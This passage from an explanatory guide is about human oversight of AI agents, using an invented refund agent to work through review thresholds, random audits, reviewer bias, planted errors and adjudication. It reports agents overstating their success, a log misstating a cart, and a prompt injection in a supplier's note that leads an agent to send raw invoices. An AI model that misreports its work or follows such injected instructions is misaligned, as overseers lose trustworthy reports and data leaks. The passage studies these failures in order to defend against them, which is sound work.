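When costs are unequal, the company does best by choosing cases based on both stakes and confidence, which requires only 190 reviews. A single confidence threshold for all refunds could not produce this result. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* makes a similar argument about the fields of financial documents. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that researchers typically assume a constant cost of rejection, although it may vary in reality.

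The same figures help when the company doesn't have enough reviewers. It can rank the cases by how much a review would save:

| Kind of refund | Cases | Chance of error | Expected saving from one review, before its $4 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, flagged | 10 | 80% | $198 |
| Large, not flagged | 90 | 13.3% | $33 |
| Small, flagged | 90 | 80% | $18 |
| Small, not flagged | 810 | 13.3% | $3 |

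If people have time for only 100 reviews, they should read all the large refunds and none of the small flagged ones, even though the small flagged ones are six times as likely to be wrong as the large unflagged ones. If some reviews take longer than others, the company should rank cases by saving per minute of review.

A shortage of reviewers also limits how much a better flag can help. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula that connects the errors people review with the errors they leave behind:

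error rate among unreviewed cases = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors selected for review) / (1 − share of cases reviewed)

For the refund agent, the error rate among unreviewed cases is 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.9, or 13.3%. Even if all 100 cases it flagged were errors, the flags would cover only half of the 200 errors, and the rate among unreviewed cases would be 11.1%. That is still above the 8.9% threshold that applies when every error costs $50, so better self-assessment would not be enough. The company would need more reviews or fewer errors.

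The ranking also depends on whether the reviewer can do anything about the error. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can ask a person or a tool for support. They prove that an agent can limit the share of useful support it misses, while making as few requests as possible, by asking when the probability that support would improve the result is above a threshold. This differs from the probability that the agent is wrong. For example, reviewers who see only the trace can't find out whether a payment arrived, so they almost never detect that error. The company should check the ledger instead, however doubtful the agent is.

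### What a random audit finds

So far, the choice of which cases to review has relied on the actual error rate, which the company doesn't know. Suppose the company relies instead on the agent's stated confidence, which is 95% for each unflagged refund. That implies an error rate of 5%, below the 8.9% threshold for review, so the company would review none of the 900 cases. But their actual error rate is 13.3%, so people should review them. If every error costs $50, skipping these reviews raises the company's weekly cost by $1,800, from $5,000 to $6,800.

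*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The rule's arithmetic still holds, but the estimates from current agents are usually wrong because most agents overstate their chances of success.

The company won't discover the problem by reviewing flagged cases, however many it reviews. People read the 100 flagged cases and find that most are wrong, as the agent suggested, so the flag looks excellent. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) describes a similar limit in estimating a dollar total from administrative texts. Models labelled the texts that a rule accepted as safe, and human labels were available for the rest. Even when the reading budget covered every remaining text, the typical error in the total was $188 million under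 the looser of two acceptance rules, because nobody had read the accepted texts.

If people audited a random 5% of the unflagged cases, they would read about 45 a week. They would find about two errors in those cases if the agent's 95% figure were accurate, but five or six at the actual error rate. The audit should be random because customers won't complain about some mistakes, such as a refund that is too large.

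The audit is also cheap. If the unflagged error rate were 5%, each $4 audit would save only $2.25 on average, and the 45 audits would lose about $79 a week. That is a small amount to pay to guard against a mistake that costs $1,800. At the actual error rate, the audits save more than they cost.

One week's audit is too small to settle the matter, though. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the number of random reviews needed for a chosen margin of error:

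number of reviews = error rate × (1 − error rate) / (standard error)²

The company needs a standard error of 2.2 percentage points to put two standard errors between 13.3% and the threshold of 8.9%. That takes about 240 audits, or a little over five weeks. If the agent's confidence scores varied more, the company could get the same precision from fewer audits by sampling separately from groups with different accuracy.

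Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use such an audit to adjust the threshold automatically. People review every case whose confidence is below the threshold and spot-check each of the others with a small probability *γ*. The team chooses *α*, the share of all errors that it will allow to escape review. Whenever a review finds an error, the confidence threshold changes by

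*η* × (1 − *π* − *α*) / *π*

where *η* sets the size of the steps and *π* is the chance that the case had of being reviewed (1 below the threshold, *γ* above it). With *γ* = 5%, *α* = 20% and *η* = 0.01, an error in a spot-checked case raises the threshold by 0.15, and an error below the threshold lowers it by 0.002. The rise is much larger because each error that turns up in a 5% spot check stands for about 19 others that nobody saw.

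Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape differs from *α* by at most (1/*η* + 1/*γ*) divided by the expected number of errors. For the refund company, the limit would be 6 percentage points after ten weeks and 2,000 errors. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are meaningless, although people would then have to review about 80% of the cases to catch 80% of the errors. The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, and it assumes that reviewers catch every error they see. It limits the share of errors that escape, but not the harm they cause.

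A change to the agent can make an old threshold too high or too low. Suppose that version 15 of the refund agent no longer confuses "accepted" with "paid", and the error rate of its unflagged cases falls to 4%. Reviewing one of these cases now saves $1.80 and costs $4, so the company would lose almost $2,000 a week if it kept reviewing all 900. If the new version also reported 99% confidence where the old one reported 95%, the old confidence threshold would no longer select the same kind of case. After each change, the company should return to a larger random audit until it knows the new error rates.

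### Letting the agent decide when to ask

An agent makes a similar decision whenever it acts without asking for help. If it could weigh its doubts against the cost of a mistake, the company could simply tell it the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether models weigh their doubts this way.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models cases from datasets of real human behaviour. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, for instance that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint, using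 250 cases for each condition, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass half of its cases to a person.

The accuracy at which a model would pass on half of its cases was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, it was over 100%. These estimates come from a straight line fitted to the results, so a value above 100% means that the model would pass on more than half of its cases even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the result. The prompts didn't mention costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But a refund error costs 12.5 times as much as a review, so even with a perfect reviewer, the agent should act alone only when its chance of being right is above 92%. GPT-5-nano would come close to this threshold by default, while GPT-5-mini would act on refunds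 that had little better than an even chance of being right.

Caution and confidence were also largely unrelated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it asked for help without a hint. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average estimate but was still one of the most cautious models.

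The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as asking. The right policy was therefore to ask whenever the accuracy in the hint was below 75%. The table shows how often the models followed it:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

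Stating the costs helped most when the model could also reason about them. Even then, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice in about one case in eight. The tests with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition.

Training worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and ask for help if the result was above 1. The trained model made almost no mistakes at cost ratios from 2 to 50, even on the film task, which was not in its training. But when the researchers removed the hint, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

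Training therefore taught the model to do a calculation that a spreadsheet could do, but not to estimate how likely it was to be wrong. The refund agent has no hint about its error rate. The company would have to supply one from its audits, and software could then just as easily compare the error rate with the threshold.

Other research also suggests that models respond poorly to stated penalties for errors. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that several leading models almost never declined to answer, even when the penalty for an error was so high that they should have declined often. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports in its literature review that applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards gave better results in that experiment. It also describes an exception, in which models trained for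 one particular penalty beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. Training may therefore be worthwhile for a company whose penalties for errors rarely change.

Models do make some use of their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence helped predict when each of four models would decline to answer. These findings are compatible, because a model can decline more often when it is unsure and still fail to do so when mistakes matter more.

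Kiyani and colleagues compared agents' own decisions about when to ask for support with those of a separate program that learned from whether support had helped after earlier requests. Across all 12 combinations of four kinds of task and three models, a program that learned from the text of the task asked less often than the agent did while missing the same share of cases where support would have helped. Asking based only on whether the agent's confidence fell below a threshold was unreliable, sometimes requiring fewer requests than the agent's own choices and sometimes many more. The models were fairly old (GPT-4o-mini was one), and the support came from sources such as databases and a stronger model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a human reviewer would have helped.

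### Counting the reviewer as part of the system

A company ultimately needs to know how often its agent and reviewers together get a case right. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate this as

reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted cases + share reviewed × success rate after review

If the refund company reviews only the flagged cases, 92 of those 100 end up right, and its overall reliability is 0.9 × 0.867 + 0.1 × 0.92, or 87.2%.

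Chatrath and colleagues, who work mainly at the AI data company Scale AI, tested 16 agents on 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each agent, then tested it on the other half. An agent qualified if the lower 95% confidence bound on the combined reliability was at least 76%.

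| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without review, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC of stated confidence, first half | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Cases sent to review, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Combined reliability, second half | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The two agents are equally accurate, but Claude Sonnet 5's confidence was better at identifying its mistakes, so it needed about a quarter fewer reviews and still had the higher combined reliability. By the formula above, about 84% of Claude Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

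No clinician reviewed any cases in this experiment, however. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. (This is different from the refund reviewers' 90% detection rate, which leaves 98% of cases right if they review everything.) The assumption may be too generous, because the cases that agents are unsure about are probably harder for people too. The researchers therefore report the minimum percentage of reviewed cases that had to end up right for each agent to qualify, which was 68% for Claude Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. A team that doesn't know how good its reviewers are has a reason to prefer an agent that qualifies even with poorer reviews.

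The number of reviews also depended on how finely an agent graded its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five values, and the only threshold that met the target in the first half sent every case to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus separated its successes from its failures better than any other agent (an AUROC of 0.71), but it needed reviews for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, because its nearest available threshold went well past the target. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 could partly have the same cause, so a team should compare agents at several targets before choosing one.

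Across a range of targets, only 46% of thresholds that had just met the target qualified on the second half of the cases, compared with 95% when the researchers aimed 5 percentage points higher. GLM-5.2 failed even with that margin. Its combined reliability was 76.2% with only 10.9% of cases sent to review, but the lower bound was 72.5%.

Chatrath and colleagues also explain which steps a team needs to repeat after a change. If only the costs or the target change, the team can recalculate the threshold from old records. If the definition of success changes, it can rescore old traces, as long as they contain the necessary evidence. If the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes, it has to run the agent again. The refund company could use the version numbers in case 417's record to see which of these applies.

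### A sales assistant with a person at the end

*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) presents a system that combines rules about stakes with confidence thresholds. It helps a salesperson respond when a business customer asks for a discount, a different quantity or more time to pay. Ordinary software calculates the prices and profit margins. Any quote with a margin below 5% or a discount above 8% goes to a manager, whatever the model's confidence. For other quotes, a fast model decides whether to commit to the offer and whether to involve the manager. If its confidence is too low, a slower model makes these decisions, and if that model's confidence is also too low, the salesperson decides.

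Liu and Du set the thresholds on 300 simulated negotiations, choosing the lowest confidence at which no more than 10% of the accepted decisions were wrong. They then tested the system on 1,512 decisions from 500 new simulations. The fixed rules sent 42.5% of the decisions to the manager, the system settled 38.0% automatically, and 19.5% went to the salesperson. The automatic decisions on whether to commit were wrong 10.6% of the time, close to the target. The 574 automatic decisions include 53 in which the system chose to involve the manager, who was needed in only 11 of them.

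The confidence thresholds caught some risks that the fixed rules missed. In 49 cases, no rule applied but the next day's costs would push the margin below 5%. The system sent 11 of these to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, and missed 15. With the thresholds, the manager also received 90 unnecessary cases, and Liu and Du did not estimate what those would cost. They also didn't test how well a salesperson or manager would decide, because the negotiations were simulations without human participants.

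These thresholds depended on a more reliable measure of confidence than the model's own statements. Liu and Du posed each decision as a multiple-choice question and read the probability that the model assigned to each option. For the decision to commit, the calibration error was 0.016, compared with 0.125 when the same model stated its confidence as a number. The option probabilities were also better at ranking decisions by how likely they were to be wrong. A team can use this method only if it can see the model's internal probabilities and reduce the decision to a few options.

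The slower model added almost nothing. It settled only 1.5% of the decisions on whether to commit, and in a smaller test it agreed with the fast model on all 53 decisions that the fast model made alone. When the slower model handled every decision, it took a median of 47 seconds, compared with about 3 for the combined system. A company with a similar system might get equally good results by sending doubtful cases straight to a person.

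A target for the average error rate is easier to explain to managers than the cost rule, but it can let through cases that would be well worth a $4 review. Liu and Du's fast model could commit to an offer with a confidence of only 74%. If that figure was accurate, such a decision had a 26% chance of being wrong, but many safer decisions kept the average near 10%. The refund company's cost rule applies to each case separately and would send any $50 risk to a reviewer unless the confidence was above 91%.

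### Actions that cannot be undone

All of these calculations assume that a reviewer who finds an error can prevent the loss. That is true if the review comes before the payment. Afterwards, the company may recover only part of the money. If *v* is the share of the loss that a late correction can still prevent, the threshold becomes

*p* > *c* / (*dvL*)

If the company can recover only 30% of a $50 error, the threshold rises from 8.9% to 29.6%. If it can recover nothing, a later review can't save money on that case at any error rate, although it might still help to improve the agent. A false message such as the one in case 417 is fairly easy to correct the next day, but a payment to a stranger's bank account may be harder to reverse.

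Reviewing beforehand delays every case, including the correct ones, so the company should reserve it for actions that are hard to reverse. For those, it makes sense to require approval whatever the agent's confidence. If an agent can send a supplier $50,000 and the company couldn't recover a wrong payment, the threshold for review is an error rate of 0.009%. The company could then accept an unreviewed payment only if the agent's confidence was above 99.99%, and it would need nearly 34,000 similar payments without an error to show that this confidence was justified. Few companies will ever have that evidence, and a review costs only $4.

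The payment software should enforce this rule, because an agent that thinks it has finished checking may not stop to ask. In Liu and Du's system, ordinary code applies the margin and discount limits, and the models can't override them. Chatrath and colleagues built their tests on Inspect, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that can hold selected actions until someone approves or rejects them. The company could hold large payments this way and let the agent look up orders without approval.

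Approval during a task is harder to test than review at the end. For review at the end, the company can use last month's traces to calculate how many errors each threshold would have caught. But if a person rejects a payment halfway through, the agent may try a smaller one, ask the customer a question or give up, and the old traces don't show which. Chatrath and colleagues say a team has to run or simulate the agent with the approvals in place, and they leave large-scale tests to future work. The refund company could start in a test system by having people reject some correct payments as well as wrong ones, then checking whether the agent tries to send the money another way.

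## Carrying out the review and combining the verdicts

Choosing the right cases to review only helps if reviewers notice the errors in them. The refund company's cost calculations assumed that reviewers catch 90% of errors. In recent experiments, people who checked AI work caught between just under half and three quarters. The company can influence how many errors its reviewers catch by how it runs the review, starting with what the reviewer sees first.

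### Judging the evidence first

A reviewer who opens case 417 and reads that the agent is 95% sure of success has a reason to skim the ledger. The usual remedy is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the agent's opinion of it:

1. The reviewer gets the customer's request, the refund policy, the trace and the ledger entry. The software hides the self-assessment, and doesn't show whether the agent flagged the case.
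2. The reviewer enters a verdict and the evidence for it, and the software locks the entry.
3. The software reveals the self-assessment.
4. The reviewer gives a second verdict, which may be the same as the first, and explains any change.
5. The record keeps both verdicts.

The record therefore needs two fields for the human verdict. The software also has to separate the agent's work from its opinion of that work. The reviewer has to read the message "I have paid the refund" because it went to the customer, but doesn't need to see the 0.95 or the claim that nothing is unresolved until step 3. Flagged and audited cases should arrive in a single mixed queue, because knowing that a batch was flagged would reveal the agent's assessment to the reviewer.

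*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents such as research papers. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can see the model's. The tool then shows the two side by side, with the model's reasons and the passages it relied on, and logs the reviewers' objections. The paper demonstrates the tool on one simulated peer review but doesn't test whether evaluating first improves reviewers' judgement.

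Research on *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, supports this order. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises that research and distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't point out. Accepting "paid" in case 417 would be an example of the first, and overlooking a wrong payment because the agent hadn't flagged it would be an example of the second. The summary also cites an earlier finding that people rely less on an AI's recommendation when they have to decide before seeing it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. This duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*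 (July 2026).

A non-exhaustive search found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that compared the two orders for reviews of agents' work, so the size of the benefit is unknown. People who judge first can still be swayed by the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that the advice helped with this decision.

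The researchers could make those counts only because they had both judgements. A company that stores only the final verdict can't tell whether the self-assessment is helping or misleading its reviewers.

### How often people miss errors

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who relied on permission prompts during the task approved 96 of the 238 actions (40.3%) that went beyond what the agent's task required. This analysis was exploratory, and the paper's main question was whether people do better by writing rules in advance.

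Experts can also miss many of a model's errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy. The experts first scored the videos alone, then saw a model's scores and reasons and could revise their own. Dong and colleagues had secretly changed some of the model's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts objected to the 26 valid planted errors only 44% of the time, although the instructions had warned them that the model could be wrong. They also objected to 10% of the scores that were about right. The detection rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for two-point errors to 55% for four-point errors.

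The experts rarely changed their scores, though. They revised 21% of their ratings where the model's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. Only about one in six of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the reference. Scoring before they saw the model's scores may have protected them, but no comparison group saw the model's scores first.

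Seeing the unaltered scores seemed to help the experts, whose average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the researcher who set the reference scores had read the model's comments. The improvement was smaller, at 0.05 to 0.10 points, when measured against references based only on the experts' blind scores. Some of it might also have come from scoring the same videos twice.

People who check an agent often treat its log as proof of what happened. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company supervise a web-browsing agent. In one attempt at a shopping task, the participant had the agent order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed all three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. In another task, which was to work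 out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

The evidence on time pressure is weaker. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts abandoned correct judgements in about 7% of assessments with or without a time limit, but their errors seemed larger when they had to hurry. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is.

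Repeated approvals may also wear down a reviewer's attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of code changes submitted by AI agents, made by 400 people over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

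Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but acknowledge that the agents may have improved. The decline in comments fits either explanation, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on. An approval rate of 37% is also far from rubber-stamping. To show whether reviewers were missing more faults over time, the study would have needed changes with known faults, spread over the seven months.

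### Putting the evidence where reviewers can use it

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a better display helps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so a prompt that describes only the next action gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

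Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about requests like this one, half of which broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
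| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the consequence and links to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising those facts reduced wrong approvals by a further 8 percentage points, but with only 20 people per display, the adjusted estimate ranges from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The linked display didn't help when a violation depended on several intermediate steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such actions with each of the last two displays. Reviewers who saw more evidence also refused somewhat more of the permitted actions.

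The consequence sentence in the last display might read, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It comes from a recorder that logs what the agent's tools did and does not use the agent's own account. The volunteers saw correct sentences, but in a separate test, the software that has to find such problems detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A company using it would therefore also need to allow for problems that never appear on the screen.

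The source of the summary may matter more than its layout. In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a display that listed the task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met them and linked each one to the relevant steps. Overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for an ordinary log, because participants rejected fewer correct answers. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display (counts derived from the paper's averages), but their average confidence when they did so was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log. The researchers had based the marks on the agent's reasoning, so reviewers in effect saw its self-assessment first, in a more persuasive form, with green ticks even for requirements the agent wrongly believed it had met.

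Help from a model works better when people can easily check it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that pointed reviewers to the relevant passages in court files from debt cases. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and reviewing time fell by more than a quarter. A reviewer can compare a debtor's address with the cited page in seconds. The refund company's display should therefore put the sentence "I have paid the refund" beside the ledger entry from 14:10, and leave out any tick the agent supplied.

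*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build such links for long tasks. Software gives an identifier to every tool call and every paragraph of the agent's replies. It groups these into units that contain a request, the agent's action and its response, then groups related units. A model reads the result and lists the decisions a user should check, citing the identifiers. The grouping follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model, so the model can't drop evidence while summarising.

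Sun and colleagues tested this on eight models, using 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The models had to find the decision in question from the earlier part of the session. GPT-5.6 Sol cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61% of sessions with the links and 55% with the plain log.

One of the five case studies that Sun and colleagues present closely resembles case 417. A check of an online service had passed, but only because the software reused a stored reply and never contacted the service. The agent told the user that the connection remained unverified when it had the linked evidence, but didn't mention the problem without it. Sun and colleagues did not measure whether people made better decisions.

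### When reviewers keep nearly everything

People did help build the benchmark for that study. Models drafted many of the reference answers and human reviewers checked them, much as a company's reviewers might edit a model's drafts. A second reviewer then judged the answers without seeing the first reviewer's labels.

| Reference answers | Model drafts or entries kept | Agreement between reviewers |
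|---|---|---|
| Explanations of deliberate changes to a program | 97.2% | 93.6% |
| Where a program implements a requirement | 66.5% | 92.4% |
| What the user should have checked in a real session | 64% to 75%, depending on the field | 93.0% |

The 97.2% could mean that the drafts were excellent or that the reviewers trusted them too much. Suppose that reviewers never change a correct draft. The share they change is then

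share changed = share of drafts that are wrong × share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch

Reviewers changed 2.8% of the drafts here. If they catch 90% of wrong drafts, about 3% of the drafts were wrong and 0.3% are still wrong after review. If they catch 10% at the same acceptance rate, then 28% of the drafts were wrong and 25% still are.

High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that they were checking the drafts. Two people who each approved a random 97.2% of the drafts would agree on 94.6% of them. Good drafts are still a more plausible explanation here than careless approval. A model had made the changes and a test had confirmed each one, so they were fairly easy to describe. Reviewers also replaced about a third of the drafts on the harder question of where a program implements a requirement, which suggests that they were reading them. But this is only indirect evidence.

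Planting errors directly tests whether reviewers catch false self-assessments. The company takes finished cases, makes some of the self-assessments false, and mixes the cases into the ordinary queue. If reviewers keep 97% of genuine drafts but reject 90% of the planted errors, the genuine drafts are probably good. If they keep nearly all the planted errors too, the acceptance rate is weak evidence of the drafts' quality.

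The reviewer must be able to find the planted errors. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but discarded 8 of them, because the experts' views were unclear or spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. For refunds, the company could copy a case where the agent reported payment and change the ledger entry from "completed" to "pending". The company should plant subtle errors as well as obvious ones, because Dong and colleagues' experts caught nearly twice as many of the largest errors as of the smallest. Some of the plants should be false alarms, in which the self-assessment marks a correct refund as doubtful.

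The company should plant errors in both flagged and unflagged cases and compare reviewers' first verdicts with their second. The first verdicts show how many errors reviewers catch from the evidence alone. If they catch 90% at first but only 70% after reading a confident self-assessment, the self-assessment is swaying them.

Ordinary work contains too few known errors to measure reviewers' detection rate. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A representative sample of 100 would contain two defects, so missing one would halve the measured rate. If reviewers find 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%. At $4 a review, the test costs $200.

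Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, though not where. Knowing this may make them more careful, which is useful if the planting continues but misleading if it happens only once a year. Software must remove the planted cases before anyone pays a customer, counts the agent's errors or uses the records for training.

### When the agent and the reviewer disagree

Suppose reviewers read the 100 flagged cases from the invented week and a random 100 of the other 900. Using only the evidence, they find errors in 72 of the flagged cases and 12 of the randomly chosen ones.

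| | Reviewer finds no error | Reviewer finds an error |
|---|---|---|
| Agent was confident | 88 cases. Accept the work, and send a small random sample to a second reviewer. | 12 cases. Correct the refund, record the agent's overclaim and look for the same error in cases that nobody read. |
| Agent was doubtful | 28 cases. Read the agent's reason. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, ask a second reviewer. | 72 cases. Correct the refund, and check that the agent and the reviewer found the same problem. |

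If a case is still unresolved, as case 417 was at 14:10, it doesn't belong in any of these boxes yet.

The 28 cases that the agent flagged and the reviewer accepted are worth a second review. The agent was wrong in 80 of the flagged cases, but reviewers found only 72 of those errors, so eight of the 28 cases contain an error that the reviewer missed. A second review of all 28 costs $112. Even if the second reviewer catches only half of the eight errors, because they are hard to spot, the company saves $200. The 88 cases that both the agent and the reviewer accepted contain only about one error, so a second review of them would cost $352 and save at most about $65.

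The agent can be right even when every reviewer disagrees. One of the videos in Dong and colleagues' study placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, when it happens before meiosis begins. The model identified the error, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, so a majority vote would have accepted it too. One expert commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. Adding reviewers with the same gap in their knowledge would not have helped, but checking a biology textbook would have. Dong and colleagues found up to 16 cases in which the model may have noticed something that the group had overlooked, though some of these may be ordinary differences of opinion.

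*Adjudication* means settling such a disagreement. The company should first look for outside evidence, such as the ledger entry. If the question requires judgement, such as whether a message was misleading, a second reviewer should decide from the evidence without seeing either existing verdict.

One reason to hide those verdicts is *anchoring*, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes the classic demonstration by Tversky and Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A colleague's verdict is relevant, so it may well have a stronger pull.

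Once the second reviewer has entered a verdict, the software can show them the agent's and first reviewer's reasons, preferably without names. The second reviewer then makes the final decision. If the two people still disagree, the company could ask a third, as *HAS-Bench* does, or record that its policy is unclear. If two careful reviewers keep reading a refund rule differently, the company probably needs a better rule.

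In Dong and colleagues' study, the adjudicator saw the model's comments before setting the reference scores. The model's average error was 0.55 points against those scores and 0.85 against the experts' blind scores. The adjudicator may have recognised that the model was right in places, or may have been swayed by it, and the study can't distinguish between the two. The adjudicator disagreed with the model on 47% of the scores, so they weren't simply copying it.

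The company also shouldn't send only disagreements to a second reviewer. If it does, every verdict that changes will move towards the agent's opinion, and the agent will look more accurate than it is. Having the second reviewer also check a random sample of the cases where the agent and the first reviewer agreed can reveal errors that both missed.

### Estimating how many refunds went wrong

The company can now estimate the agent's error rate from the reviewers' first verdicts. Pooling all 200 cases gives 72 + 12 = 84 errors, or 42%, which is far too high because half of the reviewed cases came from a flagged group that makes up only a tenth of the week's work.

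Each group should count in proportion to its size:

0.1 × 72% + 0.9 × 12% = 18%

If reviewers catch 90% of errors, the 18% they found is only nine-tenths of the total:

18% / 0.9 = 20%

This matches the 200 errors in 1,000 cases that the invented company actually had, but a real audit would rarely come out so exactly. Reviewers read every flagged case, so nearly all the sampling uncertainty comes from the audit of 100 unflagged cases. Its standard error, carried through the same weighting and correction, is

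0.9 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100) / 0.9 ≈ 3.2 percentage points

The 95% interval is about two standard errors either side of the estimate, or roughly 14% to 26%.

This calculation assumes that the audit is random, so reviewers mustn't skip cases that look tedious, and that all the cases come from the same version of the agent. It also assumes that the 90% detection rate applies to both groups, which may be untrue if reviewers can guess which cases the agent flagged. If they caught 95% of errors in flagged cases but only 70% in the others, the estimate would be 23%.

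Reviewers also mustn't mark correct refunds as wrong. If they do, the estimate needs another correction:

true error rate = (rate found − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

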